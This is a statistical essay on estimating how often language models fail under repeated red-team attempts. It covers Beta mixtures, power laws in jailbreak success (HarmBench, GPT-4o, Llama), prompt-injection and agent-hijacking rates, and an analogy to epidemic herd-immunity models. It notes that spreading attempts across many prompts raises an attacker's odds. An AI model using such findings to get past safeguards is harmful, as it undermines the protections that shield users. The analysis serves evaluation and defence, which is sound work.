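Neither shortcut is necessary if the mixing distribution is known. U(k) is the average of (1−p)^k over prompts, and for a Beta distribution this average has an exact formula. The density of Beta(a, b) is p^(a−1) × (1−p)^(b−1), divided by a constant B(a, b) that makes the total probability 1. Multiplying by (1−p)^k only raises the second exponent by k, so the integral of the numerator becomes B(a, b+k). Therefore

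U(k) = B(a, b+k) / B(a, b) = Γ(a+b) Γ(b+k) / (Γ(b) Γ(a+b+k)).

The last step uses the identity B(a, b) = Γ(a)Γ(b)/Γ(a+b), where Γ is the Gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole and satisfies Γ(x+1) = xΓ(x). Applying that rule k times to the top and bottom of the ratio leaves a product of k fractions, b/(a+b) × (b+1)/(a+b+1) × …. For the fictional model, this is the product 1.8/2 × 2.8/3 × 3.8/4 × … that gave F(10) earlier. For large k, U(k) shrinks roughly in proportion to k^(−a), a power law, so with a = 0.2 about 63% of the clean prompts are still clean after ten times as many attempts.

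The table compares the exact values with the two shortcuts. The plug-in column is the average forecast from tests with ten attempts per prompt.

| Attempts k | True F(k) | Homogeneous | Plug-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 34% | 65% | 29% |
| 100 | 57% | above 99.99% | 34% |
| 1,000 | 73% | above 99.99% | 34% |

Plug-in extrapolation gives too low an estimate even for k = 10, where the team could just count the prompts that failed. A prompt with one failure in ten attempts has failed within ten attempts, but the formula gives it only a 65% chance of failing at least once.

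The true values lie between the two forecasts, as the inequalities require. But the range, from 34% to more than 99.99%, is too wide to help a red team much. Narrowing it requires estimating how failure probabilities vary, as better estimators do.

### Why failures become rarer among the remaining prompts

The hazard is the chance that the next attempt fails, given that none has failed so far. Among prompts that are clean after n attempts, the share that stay clean on the next one is U(n+1)/U(n). Going from U(n) to U(n+1) adds one more fraction to the product, (b+n)/(a+b+n), so the hazard is

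1 − (b+n)/(a+b+n) = a/(a+b+n).

For the fictional model, the hazard after n clean attempts is 0.2/(2+n), which is 10% on the first attempt, 1.7% after ten clean attempts, 0.2% after 100 and 0.02% after 1,000.

Among prompts that haven't failed yet, the average failure rate is much lower after ten attempts than at the start, even though each prompt's own failure rate stays the same. A prompt that fails half the time has about a one in 1,000 chance of getting through ten attempts without a failure, while a prompt that fails once in 1,000 attempts has a 99% chance. By then, nearly all the prompts that fail easily have dropped out of the group.

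Vaupel and Yashin (1985), in *Heterogeneity's Ruses*, collected examples of this effect. Released prisoners as a group reoffend less often as time passes, but each individual's risk may not be falling. In their illustration, 80% of a group have a constant risk of 0.06 per unit of time and the rest have a constant risk of 0.01. The group's risk starts at 0.05 and falls to about 0.014 by time 75, as the high-risk members leave. They also cite oil exploration, where discoveries can become rarer even as geologists improve, because the big, easy fields are found first. A red team working through a fixed list of prompts should likewise expect to find fewer new failures each week, and that decline alone doesn't show that the model has improved or that the team has got worse.

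Updating the failure rate after ten attempts still overestimates F(100), because the hazard keeps falling. Suppose a red team drops the pooled rate and assumes that the 66 clean prompts will keep failing at their current 1.7% per attempt. This gives 85% for F(100), which is better than 99.99% but still far above 57%. The clean prompts also differ from each other, so using their average rate makes the same mistake on a smaller scale.

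Businesses face the same forecasting problem with subscriptions, where a cancellation counts as the failure. In *How to Project Customer Retention*, Fader and Hardie (2007) used data on two groups of customers over 12 years. Among regular customers, 37% left in the first year, but only about 5% of those who remained after 11 years left in the twelfth. Fader and Hardie fitted curves to the first seven years to predict how many customers would remain after 12. An exponential curve, which assumes a constant rate of leaving, gave predictions that were 54% too low for regular customers and 30% too low for high-end ones. The Beta mixture's predictions were 2% and 4% too high. *A comparison of the beta‐geometric model with landmarking for dynamic prediction* describes how fertility researchers use the same mixture for couples trying to conceive. In this model, each couple has a constant chance of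 conceiving per cycle, but the average chance falls among those who haven't yet conceived.

Even with a good fit, data on when each customer left can't show whether individual customers stayed the same or became more loyal with time. A red team can check for such a change because it can keep running a prompt after the first failure. If the fictional model has stayed the same, the red team should still expect ten failures when it makes an eleventh attempt on all 100 prompts, with about one from the 66 clean prompts and nine from the other 34. If the model had become safer during the test, the total would tend to be lower.

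### When the pooled rate is enough

The homogeneous formula is correct when every attempt uses a fresh prompt. Each attempt then fails with probability m, independently of the others, so the chance of at least one failure in M attempts is 1 − (1−m)^M. The spread of failure probabilities doesn't matter, because no prompt gets a second attempt. Feng and colleagues derive the same result for a stream of attacks that each target a randomly chosen request.

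The chance that at least one of 100 fresh prompts fails is therefore 99.997%, even though that figure was so wrong as a forecast of F(100). The chance is the same for Beta(0.2, 1.8) and Beta(20, 180), since both have a mean of 10%. The mean must match the traffic, however. If only one request in 1,000 resembles the tested prompts and the others never fail, the average failure probability is 0.01%, and the chance of at least one failure in 10,000 requests is 63%.

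Real use often falls between trying a new prompt each time and repeating a single prompt. If someone tries J random prompts k times each, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − U(k)^J. For 100 attempts on the fictional model, this is 57% with one prompt, 98.4% with ten prompts tried ten times each, and 99.997% with 100 prompts tried once each. The expected number of failures is ten in every case. An attacker who would accept any bad output therefore does better by spreading attempts across many prompts, but one who wants the answer to a particular request can't do this.

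The fresh-prompt formula also assumes that m is known. Suppose a developer thinks the average failure probability is either 1% or 19%, with equal odds. Using the expected value of 10% gives a 65% chance of at least one failure in ten fresh prompts, but calculating the chance for each possibility and averaging the results gives 49%. The gap comes from Jensen's inequality, which applies here to uncertainty about the model rather than to differences between prompts.

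### How variation widens the error bar

The pooled rate is less precise than it would be with the same number of independent attempts, because results from the same prompt are correlated. For two attempts on the same random prompt, the correlation is the chance of a failure on the second attempt if the first was a failure, minus that chance if the first was not. In the fictional model, this is 0.40 − 0.067, or 1/3. The correlation also equals the variance of the failure probabilities, 0.03, divided by the variance of a single attempt on a random prompt, 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09.

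With n attempts on each prompt and a correlation of ρ between them, the variance of the pooled rate is 1 + (n−1)ρ times what it would be if all the attempts were independent. Statisticians call this factor the design effect. It comes from the variance of the sum of one prompt's n results, which has n terms of 0.09 for single attempts and n(n−1) terms of ρ × 0.09 for pairs of different attempts. Dividing the total by n × 0.09, the variance under independence, gives 1 + (n−1)ρ. For ten attempts per prompt and ρ = 1/3, the design effect is 4, so 1,000 attempts on 100 prompts estimate the rate only as precisely as 250 attempts that each use a different prompt. The 95% margin of error is 3.7 points either way, while a standard calculator would give 1.9 for 1,000 attempts.

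More attempts on the same prompts soon add little information. When the correlation between attempts on a prompt, ρ, is 1/3, ten attempts are worth 2.5 independent ones and 100 are worth 2.9. The limit is 1/ρ, or 3. Repeated judging has a similar limit. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports tests in which language models rated each item ten times. On one benchmark, the correlation between ratings was 0.50 to 0.93, so the ten ratings were worth only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

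Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured the correlation in a test of programming ability. They ran 16 models five times on each of 99 problems, with two versions of the instructions. The correlations ranged from 0.59 to 0.95, well above the fictional model's 1/3. About 80% of the time, a model either solved a problem in all five runs or failed in all five. For the median model, unlimited repetition would narrow the margin of error by only 14%. The runs used a low temperature of 0.3, and Zhou and colleagues caution that repetition may matter more at higher temperatures.

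They also found that the usual margin of error, which treats all runs as independent, was about half as wide as it should be for predicting performance on new problems and about twice as wide as it should be for the 99 problems themselves. On a fixed list, the only uncertainty comes from random variation between runs. The fictional model shows a milder version of this problem. The usual formula gives a standard error of 0.95 points, but the correct value is 1.9 for the average over new prompts and 0.77 for the average over the 100 tested prompts.

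Repeating prompts can still make sense if new ones are expensive. Zhou and colleagues derive the number of attempts per prompt that estimates the average failure probability most precisely for a given budget. This number is the square root of (w/v) × (c_p/c_g), where p is a prompt's failure probability, w is the average of p(1−p), v is the variance of p, c_p is the cost of a new prompt and c_g is the cost of an attempt. In the fictional model, w/v is 2, so ten attempts per prompt is best if a new prompt costs as much as 50 attempts.

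Correlation also weakens the evidence from a test with no failures. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that if the failure rate is 1%, a test needs 299 attempts to have less than a 5% chance of finding nothing. The calculation assumes approximately independent attempts, such as one attempt on each of 299 fresh prompts. A red team might instead make ten attempts on each of 30 prompts. If failure probabilities follow Beta(0.02, 1.98), which has a mean of 1% and the same correlation of 1/3, the chance of finding nothing is 30%. To bring it below 5%, the team would need 74 prompts, or 740 attempts, about 2.5 times as many as with fresh prompts. The increase is smaller than the design effect of four because the design effect describes the variance of the pooled rate, not the chance of seeing no failures.

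## How much does the failure probability vary between prompts in practice?

The distribution in the last section, Beta(0.2, 1.8), is invented, so the errors there matter only if failure probabilities vary about as much between real prompts. Checking this takes far more than ten attempts per prompt. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed results from two earlier experiments with up to 10,000 attempts per item.

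In the first experiment, seven models from Pythia, a family of small open research models, tried 128 mathematics problems 10,000 times each. This experiment counted correct answers rather than failures, but the statistics are the same. In the second, an automated attack tried 159 harmful requests from a public list called HarmBench on seven chat models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The experimenters stopped trying a request after its first failure, or after 10,000 attempts without one. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the failure rates are out of date, but the shape of the curves is more likely to carry over.

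### A power law made of exponentials

For every model except one, the results roughly followed the formula

−ln F(k) = a × k^(−b),

where a and b are constants fitted to each model. When F(k) is close to 1, −ln F(k) is almost the same as U(k), the share of items still without the event. The exponent b sets how quickly retrying wears that share down. With b = 0.2, ten times as many attempts reduce −ln F(k) by 37%. With b = 0.5, they reduce it by 68%. The fitted exponents ran from 0.194 for the smallest Pythia model to 0.370 for the largest, rising with size, and from 0.256 to 0.492 for the chat models.

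The fitted curves for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini both start at a failure rate of 2.6% on the first attempt, but their exponents are 0.395 and 0.492, so after 100 attempts GPT-4o's curve reaches 55% and GPT-4o mini's reaches 69%. If every prompt had the same 2.6% chance of failure on each attempt, both would reach 93%.

A power law is surprising here because U(k) for a single item with probability p is (1−p)^k. This decays exponentially, shrinking by the same factor with every attempt, and eventually falls far below any power law. Schaeffer and colleagues plotted a separate curve for each item and found exponential decay each time, even though the average over items followed a power law.

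The plots for single items are weaker evidence of a constant probability than they look. Schaeffer and colleagues computed each curve from only the numbers of attempts and events, using the standard unbiased formula for F(k). That formula gives a nearly exponential curve regardless of the order of events, so an item whose probability drifted during the test would have produced the same plot. The plots are better evidence of how widely the probabilities differ between items, and this spread makes the many exponential curves combine into a power law.

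### Prompts that almost never fail

Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, as k grows, −ln F(k) becomes proportional to k^(−b) if and only if the density of the failure probabilities becomes proportional to p^(b−1) as p approaches zero. The "only if" half needs some mild regularity conditions. The density's shape away from zero doesn't affect the exponent.

This happens because prompts that have not failed after k attempts mostly have a failure probability p below about 1/k. Making ten times as many attempts lowers that threshold tenfold, and the density of p near zero determines how many prompts are still below it. If that density is C × p^(b−1), the share of prompts below 1/k is (C/b) × k^(−b), so lowering the threshold tenfold leaves a fraction 10^(−b) of them below it. For b = 0.2, that fraction is 63%, as before.

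The exact constant takes one more step. For small p, (1−p)^k is close to e^(−kp), so for large k

U(k) ≈ ∫ C p^(b−1) e^(−kp) dp = C Γ(b) k^(−b).

The last equality comes from substituting t = kp, which takes k^(−b) out of the integral and leaves the definition of the Gamma function.

For the fictional model, the density of Beta(0.2, 1.8) near zero is proportional to p^(−0.8), so b is 0.2. The constant C Γ(b) is 1/Γ(1.8), or 1.07. The formula therefore gives U(1,000) = 1.07 × 1,000^(−0.2) = 27%, and the exact value is also 27%. The rule of thumb about the threshold works too, since 29% of the prompts have a failure probability below one in 1,000.

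The exponent is harder to read off a plot of −ln F(k), because −ln F(k) is close to U(k) only when few clean prompts are left. In the fictional model, the slope of that plot corresponds to an exponent of 0.33 between one and ten attempts, 0.25 between 100 and 1,000, and still 0.23 between 1,000 and 10,000. A power law drawn through the values at one and 10,000 attempts would have an exponent of 0.27. The published exponents may therefore be somewhat too high to describe the density near zero. Measured the same way, the fictional model's exponent would fall within the range published for real models.

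The fictional model resembles real data less closely at the high end of the distribution. It fails more than half the time on about one prompt in twenty. In most of the data that Schaeffer and colleagues examined, the highest probability for any item was much lower, such as 1% or 10%, and the fitted distributions needed an extra parameter for this maximum.

It isn't clear why so many lists of items have this kind of density near zero. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that benchmark designers deliberately include a range of difficulties, and that researchers pay more attention to data with a striking pattern. Both explanations concern how the lists were built or why researchers noticed them, more than how language models behave, so a red team that writes its own prompts can't assume that an exponent from HarmBench applies to them.

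### The model that broke the pattern

The exception was Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta. Its −ln F(k) fell faster than any power law, although the curve for each request was still exponential. Schaeffer and colleagues attribute this to a lack of requests with tiny failure probabilities, which would have slowed the average's decline. The attack worked on all 159 requests within the 10,000 attempts allowed.

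This fits the theorem but is a weak test of it, since a curve that reaches 100% can't be a power law. Every finite list of prompts eventually behaves this way if no prompt is completely safe. Once k is well beyond one divided by the lowest failure probability on the list, the clean share falls exponentially. A power law for 159 requests can therefore only hold over a limited range of attempt counts. For most of the chat models, that range extended to the end of the experiment.

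The other fictional model, Beta(20, 180), illustrates the same point. It technically has a power law too, with exponent 20, but after 100 attempts per prompt only about one prompt in 5,000 has produced no failures. A red team with 159 prompts would almost certainly see failures on all of them by then.

The experiment also had a flaw that affects the harmful requests more than the mathematics problems. Attempts ran in batches of 60 and stopped at the first failure, so most requests have only one or a few recorded failures, which is little data for estimating a probability. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suspect it is why two ways of estimating the exponent agreed less well for the harmful requests, but they regard it as a minor correction to the overall result.

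### Rankings that reverse

Feng and colleagues used the same 159 requests but avoided this flaw because they didn't stop at the first failure. They fitted a Beta distribution for each of 12 combinations of attack, model and judge, which gave exponents from 0.15 to 1.44. The fit was acceptable for nine of the 12.

With exponents this different, which of two attacks does better can depend on how many times each is tried. Against GPT-4.1-mini, the attack ADV-LLM did better than a rival on the first attempt, but by the 15th attempt the rival was ahead. After 1,000 attempts, the rival had worked on 92.6% of the requests and ADV-LLM on 75.2%, a gap of about 28 requests.

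The fitted distributions explain the reversal. ADV-LLM's is Beta(0.16, 0.44), with a mean of 27%, and the rival attack's is Beta(0.37, 2.14), with a mean of 15%. Under ADV-LLM, the model fails more than half the time on about a quarter of the requests, and these account for most of the high average. But it fails less than 1% of the time on 38% of the requests, compared with 26% under the rival. After a few attempts, the model has failed at least once on all the easy requests, and the rival then overtakes ADV-LLM because it has fewer resistant requests.

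Homogeneous extrapolation cannot predict this reversal, because it always gives the attack with the higher average a higher forecast. For 15 attempts, it forecasts success rates of 99% for ADV-LLM and 91% for the rival, while the fitted distributions give 52% and 56%. If real attackers retry, a developer who relies on single-attempt rates to decide which attack to defend against first would choose the wrong one.

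Changing the judge can also change the exponent. When the rival attacked Llama 3.1 8B, the fitted exponent was 0.81 with the more lenient judge and 0.54 with the stricter one. The share of requests that failed within 1,000 attempts was 97.6% with the lenient judge and 88.0% with the stricter one. The exponent therefore depends on the whole test set-up, including the rule for what counts as a failure, so two red teams with different judges shouldn't expect to find the same exponent.

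The fits also show how strongly attempts on the same request are correlated. For a Beta distribution, the correlation is 1/(a+b+1), which is 1/3 in the fictional model. Across the 12 combinations it ranges from 0.06 to 0.63. Homogeneous extrapolation can be wrong even when the correlation is low, because the correlation depends mostly on the requests that fail often, while F(k) for large k depends on the requests that rarely fail. The lowest correlation, 0.06, is for the rival attack on Llama 3.1 8B with the stricter judge, where the average failure probability is 3.2%. Homogeneous extrapolation from 3.2% predicts that practically every request will fail within 1,000 attempts, but 12% of requests didn't fail.

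### Repeated runs of AI agents

Results from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, suggest that AI agents, which work through tasks in many steps using software tools, do not vary more from run to run than chat models, even though a small early difference can change an agent's later steps. METR gives agents software tasks, runs them several times on each, and estimates how long a task they can complete.

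Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed these runs for 26 AI systems and 228 tasks. In 83% of the records, each covering one system's runs on one task, the runs either all succeeded or all failed to complete the task. They compared this with the roughly 60% predicted by a model in which a system's chance of success depends only on how long the task takes a human, and runs are independent.

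That prediction already allows for long tasks being harder than short ones, so the extra agreement must come from something else shared by runs on the same task. The most likely explanation is that tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty. The fictional model's results also agree more than expected. After ten attempts per prompt, 66% of its records are unanimous, almost all of them with no failures, compared with 35% if every prompt failed 10% of the time.

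Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, uses the same surplus to gauge how much tasks of a given length differ, by checking how often two runs of the same task both succeed. If a system always or never solves each task, two runs both succeed exactly as often as one run does. The method works only if nothing else links the runs, because a bug in the test environment that affected every run of a task would also make the runs agree.

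Differences in task difficulty don't explain all of the agreement between runs. Nguyen and Fithian fitted a more detailed model with one difficulty score per task and one ability score per system, but still added a correlation between runs of the same system on the same task, because the two scores don't fully describe how a particular system performs on a particular task. If the same is true of harmful prompts, a prompt that rarely works on one model may work often on another of similar overall safety, so a red team can't reuse the list of prompts one model resists when testing the next. METR's data can't settle this because they record whether agents completed software tasks, not whether they produced harmful outputs.

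### Published failure rates after many attempts

Evaluators have also begun to publish failure rates for repeated attempts. In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. It reports results for agent hijacking, a form of prompt injection, on five malicious tasks with an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. The average success rate of the attacks was 57% with one attempt and 80% with 25. If every attempt on every task had a 57% chance of success, the chance that all 25 attempts on a task would be unsuccessful would be less than one in a billion.

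The table lists this alongside Anthropic's prompt-injection result for Claude Opus 4.8 and several results from Feng and colleagues. In the rows from Feng and colleagues, the single-attempt rate is the mean of the fitted Beta distribution.

| Test | One attempt | Attempts k | Measured F(k) | Homogeneous forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, agent hijacking | 57% | 25 | 80% | above 99.99% |
| Feng and colleagues, ADV-LLM on Llama 3.1 8B, stricter judge | 57% | 20 | 94% | above 99.99% |
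| Anthropic, prompt injection on Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 10 | 62.8% | 97.7% |
| Feng and colleagues, ADV-LLM on GPT-4.1-mini, lenient judge | 27% | 200 | 67% | above 99.99% |
| Feng and colleagues, Jailbreak-R1 on GPT-4.1-mini, lenient judge | 20% | 20 | 84% | 98.9% |
| Feng and colleagues, rival attack on Llama 3.1 8B, stricter judge | 3.2% | 1,000 | 88% | above 99.99% |

The forecast is too high in every row, but the size of the error varies. The first two tests have the same single-attempt rate, but 20% of the attacks in CAISI's test had not worked after 25 attempts, while only 6% of the requests in the other test had produced no failures after 20. A Beta distribution would need a correlation of about 0.7 between attempts to match both of CAISI's published averages, compared with a fitted correlation of 0.36 for the second test. CAISI's figure is based on only five malicious tasks, so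 a different choice of tasks could have changed it a lot.

CAISI also looked at the tasks separately. Some attacks worked far more often than average and others far less, and the tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to running a malicious program. A developer can learn little about risk from the average without also knowing which tasks make up the resistant 20%. A model that refuses to send the email but runs the program is riskier than one that does the reverse, even if both have the same F(25).

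Broadwater found that all four models tested had fewer clean prompts after 100 attempts than after three. This is little evidence that failure probability varies between prompts, because it would also happen if every prompt had the same probability. Broadwater also found large differences between the 18 risk categories in the test, and no model had a low failure rate in all of them. These differences show that some prompts fail much more often than others, but they are weak evidence that whole categories do, because each category contained only five prompts and a single prompt that always fails adds 20 percentage points to its category's rate.

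## What does epidemic modelling contribute?

Epidemic modellers have a problem much like the red team's, because people differ in how easily they catch a disease. A model that treats everyone as average predicts epidemics that are too large, just as homogeneous extrapolation predicts failures on too many prompts. Modellers correct for this with a formula that needs one extra number, a measure of how much people differ, and the same formula works for prompts. However, modellers disagreed sharply about its value during the COVID-19 pandemic, and their dispute is a warning against correcting too much.

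### How an epidemic slows down

The reproduction number is the average number of people each infected person infects. Its value at the start of an epidemic, when nobody is immune, is called R0. With an R0 of 3, one case leads to 3 more, then 9, then 27. People who recover usually become immune, so a growing share of an infected person's contacts can't catch the disease. If everyone starts out equally susceptible and a share S of the population hasn't caught the disease yet, the reproduction number falls to R0 × S. With an R0 of 3, the epidemic shrinks once S is below one third, because each case then leads to less than one new case on average.

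The herd immunity threshold is the share of people who must be immune for this to happen, here 1 − 1/3, or 67%. *Key questions for modelling COVID-19 exit strategies* defines it as the point at which the reproduction number drops below one in an otherwise uncontrolled epidemic, and warns that reaching it doesn't mean the epidemic is over. People still catch the disease, but in falling numbers.

The 67% is too high if some people are more susceptible than others, because the most susceptible tend to catch the disease first. Suppose half the population has a susceptibility of 1.8 and the other half 0.2, so the average is 1. By the time 51% of people have caught the disease, it has reached 83% of the more susceptible half and only 18% of the other half. The average susceptibility of those who haven't caught it has dropped to 0.47. If both halves are equally infectious, the reproduction number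 is now 3 × 0.49 × 0.47, or about 0.7, and the epidemic is shrinking. The standard formula leaves out the 0.47, so it gives 1.5 and predicts further growth.

*Herd immunity under individual variation and reinfection* (Montalbán, Corder and Gomes, 2022) explains that vaccinating people at random has no such effect. It removes susceptible and resistant people alike, so the threshold stays at 67%. Similarly, fixing prompts that failed in testing reduces failures more than fixing prompts at random. In an average test of the fictional model with failure probabilities from Beta(0.2, 1.8), 34 of 100 prompts fail at least once in ten attempts. Fixing those 34 would cut the average failure probability across all 100 from 10% to 1.1%, while fixing 34 at random would cut it only to 6.6%.

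### Frailty and the gamma correction

Demographers worked out the mathematics for deaths. In *The impact of heterogeneity in individual frailty on the dynamics of mortality*, Vaupel, Manton and Stallard (1979) used "frailty" to mean an unobserved, lasting difference between people in how readily they die. In their model, a person's risk of dying at a given age is the baseline risk for that age multiplied by their frailty. Frail people die earlier, so survivors are less frail on average, and the death rate of the whole population rises more slowly with age than any individual's risk does. *The Deviant Dynamics* mentions an earlier use of a similar idea, in a 1954 study of labour turnover that let the rate of leaving a job vary continuously between workers.

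In an epidemic, catching the disease takes the place of dying. Tkachenko, Maslov and colleagues (2021), in *Time-dependent heterogeneity leads to transient suppression of the COVID-19 epidemic*, start with a person's susceptibility a, scaled so that the population average is 1. At time t, someone of average susceptibility catches the disease at a rate J(t), which depends on how many infectious people are around. Someone with susceptibility a catches it at the rate a × J(t). If Z is the sum of J over time, or the total exposure so far, the chance that this person has not yet caught the disease is e^(−aZ). The share of the population that hasn't caught it is the average of these chances,

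S(Z) = ∫ f(a) e^(−aZ) da,

where f(a) is the density of susceptibility in the population.

The integral has a simple answer if susceptibility follows a gamma distribution, a flexible family for positive quantities. With mean 1 and variance v, its density at susceptibility a is proportional to a^(1/v − 1) × e^(−a/v). Because the mean is 1, v is also the squared coefficient of variation (the variance divided by the square of the mean). Everyone is equally susceptible when v is 0, while a v above 1 means that most people are well below average and a few are very susceptible.

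After exposure Z, the density among people who haven't caught the disease is proportional to f(a) × e^(−aZ), which is

a^(1/v − 1) × e^(−a(1 + vZ)/v).

This is a gamma distribution of the same shape, with every susceptibility divided by 1 + vZ. The mean susceptibility of the remaining people is therefore 1/(1 + vZ). A little more exposure removes people from this group in proportion to their mean susceptibility, so dS/dZ = −S/(1 + vZ). Starting from S = 1, the solution is

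S = (1 + vZ)^(−1/v).

Raising both sides to the power v gives S^v = 1/(1 + vZ), which is the mean susceptibility again. We can therefore calculate the mean susceptibility of the people left from their share of the population, without knowing Z. If half of the population is left, their mean susceptibility is 1/2 when v = 1 and 1/8 when v = 3. *Unobserved population heterogeneity* (Vaupel and Missov, 2014) gives the same formula for the frailty of survivors.

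The reproduction number is R0 times the share of people still uninfected, S, times their mean susceptibility, or R0 × S^(1+v). Setting this to 1 gives a herd immunity threshold of 1 − R0^(−1/(1+v)). For an R0 of 3, the threshold is 67% when v = 0, 42% when v = 1 and 24% when v = 3.

These thresholds assume that more susceptible people are no more infectious than others. But someone who meets many people is more likely both to catch a disease and to pass it on. Montalbán and colleagues show that if infectiousness is proportional to susceptibility, the exponent becomes 1 + 2v, which lowers the threshold to 31% for v = 1 and 15% for v = 3. That comparison holds R0 fixed, but in reality the same link also raises R0, because the first people to catch the disease then tend to spread it to more people than average. El Khalifi (2026) proved in *Dependence Structure and Epidemic Outcomes in Heterogeneous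 SIR Models* that when the two traits go together, adding a little variation in susceptibility makes the final epidemic larger if average infectiousness stays the same.

### From people to prompts

A prompt with failure probability p has a (1−p)^k chance of no failures in k attempts. If we define its hazard as h = −ln(1−p), this chance is e^(−hk), the same form as e^(−aZ). The hazard is almost equal to p when p is small but exceeds it when p is large, reaching 0.69 at p = 0.5 and 4.6 at p = 0.99. Averaging e^(−hk) over prompts gives U(k), as averaging e^(−aZ) over people gives S.

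| Epidemic | Red team |
|---|---|
| Susceptibility a | Hazard −ln(1 − p_i) |
| Total exposure Z | Number of attempts k |
| Share of people not yet infected, S | Share of prompts with no failure yet, U(k) |
| Share of people infected so far, 1 − S | F(k) |
| Reproduction number, herd immunity threshold | No counterpart |

Hazards don't average 1, so the formula also needs their mean, m. The gamma correction for prompts is

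U(k) = (1 + v × m × k)^(−1/v),

where v is the variance of the hazards divided by m².

For the fictional model, the mean hazard m is 0.138 and v is about 4.85. For 100 attempts, 1 + v × m × k is about 68, and 68^(−1/4.85) is 0.42. The forecast for F(100) is therefore 1 − 0.42, or 58%, and the true value is 57%.

Skipping the conversion to hazards makes the estimate of F(100) 11 percentage points too high, even though hazards and probabilities are nearly equal for most prompts. The failure probabilities have a mean of 0.10 and a variance of 0.03, so using them directly gives v = 3, and the formula then gives 68% for F(100).

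| Attempts k | True F(k) | Correction with hazards | Correction with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 8% |
| 10 | 34% | 34% | 37% |
| 100 | 57% | 58% | 68% |
| 1,000 | 73% | 74% | 85% |
| 10,000 | 83% | 84% | 93% |

The mistake comes from the few prompts that fail most of the time. Hazards can exceed 1 but probabilities can't, so using probabilities understates how far these prompts are from the rest and makes v too low. A gamma distribution with a lower v has fewer values close to zero, so the formula underestimates the number of highly resistant prompts, and the error grows with the number of attempts. The first row provides a quick check, because the forecast at k = 1 should equal the average failure probability, and the careless version's forecast does not.

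However, the fictional model is an easy test because its failure probabilities follow a Beta distribution, which makes the hazards close to gamma-distributed. Near zero, the density of its hazards is proportional to h^(−0.8), and the density of the fitted gamma is proportional to h^(−0.79).

Epidemic modelling gives some reason to expect the correction to work for other distributions too. *Heterogeneity in susceptibility dictates the order of epidemiological models* (Rose, Medford and colleagues, 2020) shows that as an epidemic removes the most susceptible people, many different starting distributions move towards a gamma shape among the people who are left. But in simulations that started with a uniform distribution, or one with a peak at each end, the epidemic was practically over before the distribution got close to a gamma.

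For some sets of prompts it never happens. Suppose again that half of the prompts never fail and the other half fail 20% of the time. The hazards are 0 and 0.223, so m is 0.112 and v is 1. The gamma correction gives 92% for F(100), but the true value is 50%. A gamma distribution can have many hazards close to zero but none exactly at zero, so in the long run it predicts a failure on every prompt. Carlsson, Wittsten and Söderberg-Nauclér (2023), in *A note on variable susceptibility, the herd-immunity threshold*, argue that variable susceptibility in an epidemic model is equivalent to making a fraction of the population completely immune from the start. For prompts, the two assumptions lead to very different forecasts at large k, because F(k) levels off if some prompts never fail but keeps rising if they are only very resistant.

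A red team also has to estimate the distribution of failure probabilities before it can calculate m and v. It can't calculate them directly from its results, because a prompt that fails in all ten attempts has an observed failure frequency of 1, which corresponds to an infinite hazard. In the fictional model, about one test in four would include such a prompt among its 100.

### Why fixes seem to achieve so little

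Vaupel and colleagues found that standard life tables, which ignore frailty, overestimate how much health and safety measures would lengthen lives. Homogeneous extrapolation similarly overestimates the benefit of safety fixes. If a developer halves the hazard of every prompt, the chance of no failures in k attempts becomes e^(−hk/2), so ten attempts on the new version are equivalent to five on the old one. In the fictional model, F(10) falls from 34% to 26%. Homogeneous extrapolation would predict a fall from 65% to 41%, three times as many percentage points. For 100 attempts, the true fall is from 57% to 51%.

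Testing only the prompts that have not yet failed makes the fix look even worse. Vaupel and Missov prove that if one population has twice the risk of another at every level of frailty, and frailty follows the same gamma distribution in both, the death rates of the survivors converge over time. After 100 attempts per prompt, the remaining prompts fail at almost the same rate in both versions, about 0.2% per attempt. Each prompt is safer in the new version, but more of the prompts that fail easily have not yet failed. The developer can measure the fix by comparing the two versions on the same prompts, including those that have already failed.

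### What does not carry over

As long as every attempt starts in a new conversation with the same model, a failure on one prompt doesn't make a failure on another more likely. Failures therefore have no reproduction number, and no threshold after which they die out. In an epidemic, people who haven't caught the disease are partly protected by the immune people around them, but a clean prompt is protected only by its own low hazard. F(k) keeps rising with k as long as any of the clean prompts can fail.

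The prompt problem is also easier because prompts have nothing like infectiousness, so El Khalifi's complication does not arise. For a given mean hazard, variation between prompts can only lower F(k).

Exposure is also easier to handle in red-teaming, because a red team chooses how many attempts to make and can count them. Epidemiologists have to infer exposure from case or death counts, while lockdowns, seasons and people's own caution keep changing it. When an epidemic slows, they have to work out how much is due to fewer contacts and how much to the most susceptible people having already been infected. Much of the argument over COVID-19 modelling was about how to separate these two effects.

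### The dispute over COVID-19

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the usual estimate of the herd immunity threshold was 60 to 70%. In April 2020, Gomes and colleagues posted a first version of *Individual variation in susceptibility or exposure to SARS-CoV-2 lowers the herd immunity* (Gomes, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022). They looked up how much people vary in their risk of catching or spreading several infectious diseases, and found coefficients of variation mostly between 2 and 4, or a v of 4 to 16. They calculated that with this much variation, the threshold could be as low as 10 to 20%.

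In *A mathematical model reveals the influence of population heterogeneity on herd immunity*, Britton, Ball and Trapman (2020) estimated the herd immunity threshold at about 40%. Their model included differences between age groups and three levels of social activity, with a quarter of people half as active as the baseline and another quarter twice as active. They also warned that infections would surge again if governments lifted strict measures too quickly. The low estimates soon entered the political debate. *COVID-19: Rethinking the Lockdown Groupthink*, a 2021 opinion article, quotes thresholds of 43% and of 10 to 20%.

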